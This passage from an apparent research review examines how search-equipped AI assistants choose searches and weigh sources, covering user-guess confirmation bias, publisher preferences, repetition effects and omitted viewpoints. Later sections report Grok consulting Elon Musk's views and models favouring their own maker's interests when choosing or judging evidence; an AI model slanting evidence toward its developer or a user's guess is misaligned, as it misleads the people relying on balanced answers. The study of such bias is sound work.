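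None of these counts separates pages about AI from other pages. Blocking probably leaves assistants with a larger share of pages from organisations that want readers more than payment. An AI company or a campaign group has little reason to block assistants, while a newspaper that criticises both may want a licence fee first. The Japanese case that Miyazaki and Hall described fits this pattern.

### Pages written for assistants

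Some organisations write pages so that assistants will cite them. Marketers call this *generative engine optimisation*, after search engine optimisation. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-generated lists of the "best" products and rank their own first. They also note that advocacy sites are appearing among the sources for health and environmental answers.

Google has responded to mass-produced pages in general. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Should Publishers Block Google's AI From Using Their Content?*, counts four Google spam updates by early October 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026) proposes software to check whether an answer preserves a "material relationship", which could include a company's stake in a product it recommends. The paper gives no figures on how often answers omit such relationships.

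AI companies, consultancies and campaign groups all have reasons to write this kind of page about AI, but it is not known how often assistants cite such pages. Commercial motives may matter as much as political ones. A user who asks for the five most promising careers might get an answer based on a list from a company that sells AI courses. The list would favour AI whatever the model's prior, and a left-right political score for the publisher would not explain why.

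## Do starting beliefs shape what an assistant searches for and reads?

Two assistants with access to the same web can read very different pages, because the model usually chooses whether to search, what to search for and which results to open. A belief that comes up before the search can change those choices. In the best-controlled experiment, a user's wrong guess cut the accuracy of two OpenAI models by more than 40 percentage points, mainly because their searches no longer found the documents that would have corrected the guess.

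The steering claim, however, is about beliefs a model learned in training, and the evidence on those is much weaker. When two models searched for answers to questions they had got wrong, they repeated their wrong answer only 2% to 3% of the time. They did so more often if the conversation already contained that answer.

### Whether the model searches

Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 58%, Grok-4.3 for 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. If the rates are similar for questions about AI policy, GPT-5.3-chat answers most of them using only what it learned in training, so web search can't correct any slant in those answers.

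The platform's instructions account for part of the difference. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, searched the web on 634 of the prompts under its own instructions and on 478 under GPT-5.3-chat's. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 under those same instructions, so the model's own tendency to search mattered more.

Amani and colleagues think models are good at judging when they don't need to search, because the answers the models chose to give from memory scored higher for factual accuracy, completeness and relevance than those they searched for. But another language model did the scoring, and it might well give high marks to a fluent, accurate answer that leaves out half of a debate.

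Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, studied what prompts models to search. They gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news from after the models' training and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and for only 2 of the 200 general ones. They may have been responding to time cues rather than recognizing gaps in their knowledge, since 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", compared with only one of the general questions.

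The researchers took the share of news questions on which each model searched and answered correctly, then subtracted the share on which it failed to search, except where it still answered correctly for a sound reason. These two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one.

Mistral Small searched for 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On 90 of the others, it chose "not enough information" when it could have looked the answer up. Its instructions said to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know. Grok had the same instruction but searched far more.

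The question "Should governments slow down AI development?" doesn't mention time. Asking for "the latest arguments" would probably make an assistant more likely to search, but nobody seems to have tested this on questions about AI policy.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that search made models more accurate on questions that have an answer, but worse at declining to answer questions that don't. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so searching for that probability could make a model more likely to give a figure.

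### Where the search terms come from

In ordinary conversations, most search terms come from the user. Amani and colleagues traced the terms in conversations donated by 613 people and found that only a small share came from the model's own knowledge, though that share grew in later rounds.

*LiveBrowseComp* reports a very different pattern on harder questions. More than half of the queries depended on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. These questions give clues about a person or thing without naming it, so the model has to guess names to search for. A contested question about AI probably falls somewhere in between, because the user names the topic but the model has to come up with the authors, organisations and arguments.

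Models that search from their own guesses don't necessarily stick to them. In one *LiveBrowseComp* test, six models without search answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average fell to 6.2% when the models could search a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The failed searches apparently led the models to abandon answers they would otherwise have got right. Search might likewise lead an assistant to drop a sound argument about AI that it knew from training if it couldn't find a page that made the argument.

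A one-sided search can also leave the conclusion much the same. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system in which a model first writes an imaginary article about a claim, and the system then looks for real documents that resemble it. They had a small Llama model write one article in support of each claim and another against it, for 500 claims. They compared the resulting sets of documents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either:

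*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity was 0.42. If each search had returned 100 documents, about 59 would have been in both sets (59 / 141 ≈ 0.42). The system's verdicts still stayed fairly stable. A true-or-false verdict can stay the same without 41 of the documents if the other 59 support it, but losing those 41 would be more likely to weaken an answer that sets out the arguments in a debate. Llama also sometimes refused to write the supporting article for a claim it treated as false, so the search for that side had nothing to guide it.

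A mistaken belief in the user's question can cause similar problems. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested rerankers, programs that reorder search results, on queries containing a misconception. A standard reranker's top ten results contained as much of the correcting evidence as a specially trained reranker's top five.

### A wrong guess in an invented world

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) points out that most tests of it in language models present a claim and examine how the model judges the arguments. A model that searches also selects its evidence, so the bias can take effect before the model reads anything.

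To find out where this happens, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses 1,000 small worlds built from invented names, dates and events. Because these details are invented, the model can't know the answers from training. Each world contains 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, and the researchers know which answer each document supports. The model has a search tool, which returns up to three titles with snippets, and a reader, which opens one document in full.

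One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer, and three later records name Maren Corvane. In one version, the model receives only the question. In another, the user also says they think the answer is Maren Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the model to check. The model can search or open documents up to eight times before it answers. Since the user asked for a check, a good assistant should do equally well in both versions.

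The user's wrong guess can lead to a wrong answer in three ways. The search may never return a document that names Vantiel, the model may not open one that is returned, or it may open one and still answer "Corvane". The table shows how many percentage points the wrong guess took off accuracy and access to the correcting documents, over about 200 worlds per model. A negative number means an increase. The last column shows how often a model gave the user's wrong answer after opening a correcting document.

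| Model | Loss of accuracy | Fewer trials returned a correcting document | Fewer trials opened one | Wrong answer after opening one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |
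| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% |

The last three models showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu left out a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were empty.

The two GPT models mostly failed at the search itself. Luna's searches returned a correcting document in 76% of trials without a guess, but in only 20.5% with the wrong guess. The share of its queries that contained the guessed name rose from 14% to 79%. Three documents support the wrong answer and the tool returns at most three, so a query containing Corvane's name can easily return only those documents. Sol, the more capable of the two models, lost almost as much accuracy as Luna, but it never gave the user's wrong answer in the 66 trials where it opened a correcting document.

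The search tool matches keywords, so Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was looking for support or just copying the user's words. Many live web search engines also match by meaning, which might reduce the problem. But Luna's outdated answer about PayPal's chief executive also followed a query that contained the wrong name from the user's question.

When the user offered a wrong guess, Qwen3-Next still found a correcting document in 66% of trials but opened one in only 25.5%, down from 58% without the guess. MiniMax opened one in most trials but often gave the user's answer anyway. Even without the guess, it gave the wrong name 23% of the time after opening a correcting document. GLM-5 is a clearer case of failing to accept the evidence, because the guess raised its rate of this error from 1% to 25%.

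### Telling the model to look at the other side

Xiao and Yu tried two remedies on six of the models, each a single sentence in the system prompt. They told the model either to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" or to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with runs that had the same wrong guess but no added instruction.

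| Model | Look for evidence against | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling the models to look for evidence against the leading answer recovered nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy. GLM-5 gained more accuracy than it had lost, even though it opened correcting documents barely more often, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read.

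MiniMax got worse under both instructions, even though telling it to look for opposing evidence raised the rate at which it opened correcting documents by 7 points. The paper doesn't explain why. A model that has already reached the right answer may then look for evidence against it, which every one of these worlds contains. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and a developer would need to test such an instruction on a particular model before relying on it.

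More basically, the "read both sides" instruction may not recover a missing viewpoint, because it covers only the candidate answers the model has seen. If the case for slowing AI down is rare in the training text and absent from the first search results, a model could follow the instruction and still never read that case.

### Early results and early mistakes

A search can go wrong without any starting belief, just because of the order of the results. In another invented world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results has one document naming Ines Ashdown, the correct answer, one naming Maren Morrow, and one naming neither. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the Ashdown and Morrow documents, and gave the model three tool calls in total.

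Putting the wrong document first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax). Missing responses again made the result for Fable 5 uncertain. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of trials, so its small effect doesn't show better judgement.

When the researchers instead put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, but it raised Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong answers by 7.5 points. This doesn't cleanly compare searching with reading, because the full evidence has three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while the page of search results has one of each. With only three tool calls, a model might never find out which answer had more support.

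Stopping early seems to explain part of the order effect. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. In the other 142 trials, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening a document supporting the right answer.

If a slanted query puts one side at the top of live search results, the order effect could give that side a further advantage.

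Early searches in the wrong direction can also make a model less likely to change course. In a third set of worlds, Xiao and Yu began the conversation with ten searches along a dead end, then checked whether the model changed course. Qwen3-Next did so in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after ten unrelated searches of about the same length. Seven other models also changed course less often, by 3.6 to 17.4 points, while MiniMax showed no effect. Telling the model that someone else had done the earlier searches made no detectable difference. An assistant that spends its first few searches on the economic cost of an AI pause could similarly be slow to look for reasons to support one.

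### Does a model's own belief have the same effect?

None of these results shows the effect of a model's own prior beliefs. Because Xiao and Yu invented the worlds so that training couldn't help, no model had a learned view about the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The large losses came from a *user's* guess, which a model might follow because it treats the user as a reliable source or tends to agree with users. Correct guesses from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, which also fits that explanation.

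Xiao and Yu also asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching. The effect on accuracy ranged from a 6-point fall to a 9.5-point rise, and only the 9.5-point rise, in GLM-5, was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the claim that starting beliefs steer searches, because a model has little reason to stick to a guess about an invented author.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, came closer to testing models' real starting beliefs. They took wrong answers that two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, had given to difficult real-world questions without search. The models then searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for 100 of these questions. In one condition, the conversation already contained the wrong answer as the assistant's own tentative guess.

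The guess hardly affected which pages Qwen3.5 retrieved. Its first 50 pages differed from those of an ordinary run about as much as two ordinary runs differed from each other. But the guess raised the share of trials in which the model gave that same wrong answer, from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy barely fell for Qwen3.5, from 29% to 26%, and rose for Nemotron, from 13% to 19%.

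The figures without the guess may be more informative about priors. Both conditions used the same trained models, so the comparison measures the effect of *stating* a belief, not of having one. When nobody stated the belief, the models seldom kept it after searching. But these were guesses at obscure questions, and the models probably held them weakly.

Search results are less likely to change a model's answer when the fact is familiar to it. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced every search result with a document containing serious factual errors. GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, still answered 60% of a set of fairly familiar questions correctly, but almost none of a set of obscure ones. The claim that AI benefits society, which five models endorsed every time Triedman and Shmatikov asked them, may be more like a familiar fact than an obscure guess. If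 so, searching might do less to change the models' support for it, though nobody knows whether search results affect stances the way they affect factual answers.

Pagadala and colleagues also found a failure that doesn't depend on a model's starting beliefs. On a smaller set of questions, they placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the models opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of trials. Putting the decisive passage in the prompt raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 51.0 points and Nemotron's by 22.4, compared with giving them a passage that didn't settle the question. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of turns in 19 of 51 trials and gave no answer. An assistant that misses a viewpoint may therefore just be bad at reading search results, and someone who sees only its answers could mistake that for a slant.

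How a user phrases a belief also affects the answer. In tests where Pagadala and colleagues supplied the passages, accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, when a user insisted on the wrong answer. Gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. Asking an assistant to confirm that an AI pause would be pointless is therefore a different test from asking what the arguments are.

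None of these experiments gave models with different starting beliefs the same neutral question and compared what they read, so they don't test whether those beliefs steer what a model reads.

### When Grok looked up Elon Musk's views

In at least one public case, something a commercial assistant had learned seems to have directed its searches. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking for a one-word answer to whom Grok supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and the social network X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

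The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one such answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch also found Grok consulting Musk's views on several other topics. Grok didn't do this every time. Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

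Grok's system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it told the model to look for sources that represent all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When the question was changed from "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a table of arguments from both sides.

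xAI largely confirmed this explanation. On July 13, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), a note in the updated system prompt said that this was not the desired policy and that a fix to the underlying model was on the way. Two days later, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

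Willison also quotes another new instruction, which told Grok to avoid searching when a question concerns its own identity or preferences, and to trust its own knowledge and values. That stops Grok from copying Musk's posts, but it also means the answer depends on the model's starting beliefs.

The case shows that what a model knows about itself can affect which sources it chooses, even when its instructions ask for a range of views. It doesn't show that Grok had a learned position on the conflict and searched for support. The same behaviour would be a more direct problem on AI policy, because the companies that build the assistants are parties to the dispute. For example, an assistant asked whether governments should slow AI down might first look up the position of its maker, a company that a slowdown would restrict.

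## Do models favour some sources whatever they say?

Most of the models that researchers have tested favour some sources regardless of content. When a model is given the same article under two different publishers' names, its choice between them often depends on the name. These preferences are largely similar across models, which tend to choose government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts, and left-leaning and centrist US news outlets over right-leaning ones. Such preferences can determine which search results a model's answer relies on.

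It is harder to say whether this is a fault, since careful people also trust some sources more than others. No published study appears to have tested how models treat the same claim about AI when it comes from an AI company, a newspaper, a university or a blogger.

### The same text under two names

Early research looked at the text of a page rather than its publisher. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web paragraphs that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed models one paragraph from each side and recorded how often the models gave each paragraph's answer. Relevance to the question mattered most. Models chose a paragraph's answer more often if the paragraph began by saying it was about the question, while adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made little difference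 or made that answer slightly less likely. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The researchers also left out web addresses, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a publisher's name.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers by keeping the content fixed and varying the source's name. For the news test, the researchers used a model to write 25 pairs of articles, each pair covering the same story. They then attached the names of 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, right and centre of US politics, and asked each tested model which article it would publish based on journalistic standards. They balanced the order in which the articles appeared. If only the text mattered, every outlet would win about half of its comparisons, so a win rate far from half indicates a source preference.

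Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two outlets had higher standards, without showing any article. The answers show a model's *stated* preference, as distinct from the preference *revealed* by its choices between articles. They measured the strength of both by the standard deviation of the outlets' winning percentages. If a model had no preference, every outlet would win 50% of the time and the standard deviation would be zero. If it always followed a strict ranking of all 60 outlets, the percentages would be evenly spaced from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation would be about 29.

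| Model | Stated preference | Revealed preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

When asked directly which outlets they preferred, most models followed an almost perfectly strict ranking. Their preferences were weaker when they had articles to read, but still substantial in the larger models. The rankings they stated didn't always match the ones their choices showed, so asking an assistant which outlets it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will use.

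The preferences also depended on the subject. In a similar test with research papers, one model chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but only 19% for computer vision.

### Swapping the labels on real news

The assistants in Yang's audit cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones. They may have favoured what the articles said or the outlets themselves. Ordinary citations can't show which, because each article appears under its own publisher's name. Khan and colleagues separated the two explanations by swapping the publishers' names.

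The researchers took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents coverage from the left, centre and right side by side. For each event, a model read one article from each group and picked one to publish. They ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, with the names shown, and with the names swapped between two of the three articles.

Swapping the outlet names on two articles can show how much of a model's preference comes from the name and how much from the text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model picks the left-leaning outlet's article 50% of the time and the right-leaning outlet's 20% of the time. If the model responds only to the text, it will still pick the left-leaning outlet's article 50% of the time after the swap. If it responds only to the names, that figure will fall to 20%. If the figure falls to 30%, the name accounts for about 20 points of the original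 30-point gap and the text for the other 10.

In the real test, showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices a good deal, and swapping the names changed them again. Most of the larger models were more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. So part of what looks like a political lean is a preference for particular outlets, which would remain even if those outlets published something different. The text mattered too, since according to Khan and colleagues, the names increased a skew against right-leaning articles that was already there without them.

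Search may help restore a neglected viewpoint if high-ranked outlets publish it, because a model that passes over an argument in a low-ranked outlet may well accept it from a high-ranked one. But if only low-ranked outlets publish the argument, retrieving it may not be enough.

The researchers also told the models to ignore any preconceived notions about news sources and judge only the article's quality. This barely helped, and sometimes the models chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often.

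The test probably overstates the effect on an ordinary answer. Its prompt was about journalistic standards, to which an outlet's name is arguably relevant. The models also had to pick one article, whereas an assistant can use all three.

### Institutions against individuals

Real outlets have reputations, political leanings and a long history in the training text, so Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and the facts in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. One table might come from a newspaper in an invented town and the other from a social media user with a random name. The model had to choose between the two answers.

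A model might favour one of the answers even without any sources, so the researchers measured the change that the sources caused:

source preference = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources)

*P*(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. If *P*(A) is 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

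In the combined results from all the models, government ranked first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect.

Here too, the preferences models stated when asked directly which source was more credible differed from their revealed preferences. Across 195 combinations of model and source comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the revealed one but stronger in 139, and significantly reversed in 38.

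### The effect of repetition

The ranking was surprisingly easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users, and let the users' answer appear more than once. They tried three arrangements:

- Two different users each had their own copy of the same table. This moved the models towards the users' answer by an average of 33.9 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. This moved them by 30.0 points.
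- One table named both users as its sources. This moved them by only 6.2 points.

The models were responding mostly to the repeated text, since a second copy from the same user had almost five times the effect of a second user. In both arrangements with a repeated table, all 13 models came to prefer the social media answer to the government's. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

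The researchers had more success with further training, which they tried on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match it. The student saw some pairs of tables without repetition and others with one table repeated, but in both cases its target was the answer that the teacher gave *without* repetition. The training minimised

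0.2 × *D*(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, student with repetition),

where *D* is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The first term keeps the student's source preferences close to the original ones, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, when a government source competed with an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The reduction was almost as large (78.3%) when the government source competed with social media users. The researchers had trained the model only on newspapers and individuals, so the reduction extended to kinds of source that weren't included in this training.

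On the web, repetition usually comes from sites rewriting the same announcement or repeating one another. Schuster and colleagues used exact copies. Rewritten articles might have a smaller effect, but they would be harder for software to detect and remove.

### Source preferences in a real search

The experiments so far placed the competing texts directly in the prompt. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and research papers. Each search returned up to ten results, which the researchers rotated so that every result appeared once in every position. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements in the user's request.

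Every model favoured some websites and avoided others in all three areas. The researchers then looked at pairs of results where one met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of the two. The model selected the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and areas) when it came from a favoured website and the better one came from an avoided website. When the websites were swapped, the model selected the worse result 2% of the time. It did so 19% of the time when it had no clear preference about either website.

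The 68% may include differences in quality that the list of requirements missed. A label swap gives cleaner evidence. When Song and colleagues swapped the websites' names and addresses on matched results without changing the content, all 12 models selected the same item more often under the favoured label. For research papers, the closest of the three areas to a question about AI, the increase was 8.8 to 21.4 points. Most of the effect came from the web address, so removing publishers' names from the text would do little if the address stayed visible.

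The models also agreed with one another. Only two of the 12 websites that appeared most often were favoured by some models and avoided by others. Khan and colleagues likewise found similar rankings across models with strong preferences. This limits how the steering claim can be tested, because if two assistants both rank blogs low, they will leave out the same bloggers and comparing their answers won't reveal the preference.

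### Where do the preferences come from?

Khan and colleagues tested whether models pick up outlets' reputations from training text by searching ten large collections of it for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The number of such documents did not explain the models' rankings. Fox News appeared in many but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. However, the researchers counted articles that accused an outlet of lacking journalistic standards the same as those that praised it, so what people wrote about the outlets may still be the cause.

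Larger models generally had stronger preferences, perhaps because they retain more of what the training text says about each outlet. Within the Qwen and Llama families, Song and colleagues also found stronger preferences in newer models, so the problem isn't obviously fading as models improve.

Post-training matters as well. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model began as the same pretrained model, but each company trained it further in its own way. The spread of revealed preferences in the news test was 19.0 for Meta's version and 4.1 for DeepSeek's. Khan and colleagues say the preferences could develop in either stage of training.

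Song and colleagues have since shown one way post-training can create a new preference. They invented pairs of online shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between two products. The training always rewarded choosing the product that better met the request, but one shop supplied the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, when two products met the request equally well, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50%. The models developed no preference when each shop supplied the better product half the time. Training on balanced choices also nearly removed the models' existing preference for Amazon over three competitors.

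So a developer can make a model prefer certain sources without rewarding that preference directly, because good answers in the training data often come from the same sources. The experiment doesn't show that commercial models acquired their preferences this way.

None of these studies filtered the pretraining text, but filtering could plausibly change what a model knows about a source's reputation. Tice and colleagues' filter removed every document containing the word "OpenAI". A model trained on the remaining text would have little chance to learn whether people regard OpenAI as a reliable source, and might treat its publications like those of an unknown company.

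### The case for trusting some sources more

A good researcher gives a medical journal more weight than an anonymous post. The researcher usually can't repeat the study or interview the witnesses, so the publisher's record is useful evidence. Identical texts from different publishers can therefore deserve different levels of trust. If a model trusts a text more or less when only the source label changes, that alone doesn't show the model has made a mistake.

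A simple calculation shows how much a record should count. Suppose a newspaper is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of fact, and a typical blog is right 60% of the time. They contradict each other, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. The odds in favour of the newspaper are

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6 to 1.

A second blog that independently agrees with the first lowers the odds to 4 to 1, and the blogs' answer becomes the more likely one only when six agree independently. A *copy* of the first blog should not change the odds. So the preference for institutions that Schuster and colleagues found is reasonable in principle, but the effect of repeating one user's table is clearly an error.

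Some of the other results also fit this defence. It makes sense to favour a medical journal on health but not on computer vision. Song and colleagues found that models tended to favour websites whose results met users' requests well. People rely on labels too, and *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels naming a human or an AI as the author biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than models'.

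Other results don't fit this pattern. One small GPT model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. Some models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. Giving models more information didn't always remove their preference. Song and colleagues noticed that models sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by assuming it had low prices, so they added the same suitable price to both products. One Qwen model still chose the favoured shop's product about 94% of the time, down from 96%.

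The defence is also weaker for arguments than for facts. A publisher's record can help a reader judge whether a reported statistic is reliable, but if an argument gives its premises and reasoning in full, a reader can assess much of it without knowing who wrote it. Models may not assess arguments this way. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on contested topics, and varied only the supposed author. One statement called for the recognition of Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek's model gave it 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view. Those grounds don't address the argument itself. This was an extreme case, and that model's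 average drop across all topics was about 6 points.

Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that lobbyists can influence institutions and that official accounts can drown out people with direct experience. A preference for institutions could therefore make an assistant more accurate about facts but less likely to pass on a minority viewpoint.

### One warning from four publishers

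Suppose a search returns four equally well-written pages, one each from an AI company, a newspaper, a university and a personal blog. All four argue that current tests can't show whether an advanced AI system is safe to release. The last column of the table is inference.

| Publisher | Closest evidence | Likely effect on the argument's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Models favour newspapers over individuals, but rank real outlets very differently | Raises it if the model ranks the outlet highly |
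| University | Labels from favoured scholarly websites help a paper, and academic titles help slightly | Probably raises it |
| AI company | Models sometimes treat their own developer differently from its competitors | Unclear, and may depend on who made the assistant |
| Personal blog | Models rank individuals below institutions | Lowers it |

The AI company is the hardest source to judge. A careful reader would ask what the company gains from the claim. A company that says its own tests are inadequate is admitting something that could hurt it, although it might also benefit from making its product sound powerful. The reader would have more reason to doubt the same company if it said its tests were sufficient. A fixed ranking of sources would give both claims the same weight, and none of the experiments tested whether models distinguish between them.

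Models may also favour text attributed to their own maker's models. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked coding assistants to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled as GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two datasets. Telling the assistants to be fair removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

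In another test, a user with a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper suggests that people can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Only the companies' names differed between the two questions, so the model's choice of evidence depended on whether its maker stood to gain.

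In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their own maker when it is the subject of a story. They had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about AI companies, and scored how favourably each model treated its maker compared with other companies. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible favouritism and 0 is none, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no detectable favouritism. For each of the four companies whose models did, the newest model showed the least. An assistant might therefore give somewhat less weight to an article that calls its maker's safety tests inadequate, whoever published it.

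Personal blogs would probably lose the most, though they are sometimes the best source. The account of Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions came partly from Simon Willison's blog, and xAI later confirmed most of his explanation. A model that ranked blogs low might not have used his account until a newspaper repeated it. Lone critics of AI companies have the same disadvantage, particularly if no newspaper or university has taken up their argument.

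Repetition could change the order again. If the AI company issued its warning as a press release and five websites rewrote it, the assistant might find six pages with the company's version of the argument and one with the blogger's. A careful reader would count the six as one source.

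## Does the written answer keep the viewpoints in its sources?

A written answer usually keeps only some of the viewpoints in its sources. When a model writes from pages that disagree, it often presents one side, or leaves out a third to almost half of the pages. This happens even though a source supports nearly every sentence it writes. Models do much better when they have to identify the disagreement first, or read each page separately.

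There is little evidence that a model's learned slant determines which views its answer leaves out. But readers are unlikely to notice the omissions, because the answer links only to support for what the model wrote.

### One article from each side

Researchers can study the writing stage alone by giving a model balanced material and seeing what it keeps. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) did this with US political news. The study used 1,907 sets of three articles from AllSides, one each from the left, centre and right. For each set, a model wrote a question that any of the three articles could answer alone, so differences between the sides would come from their choice of facts rather than from missing information.

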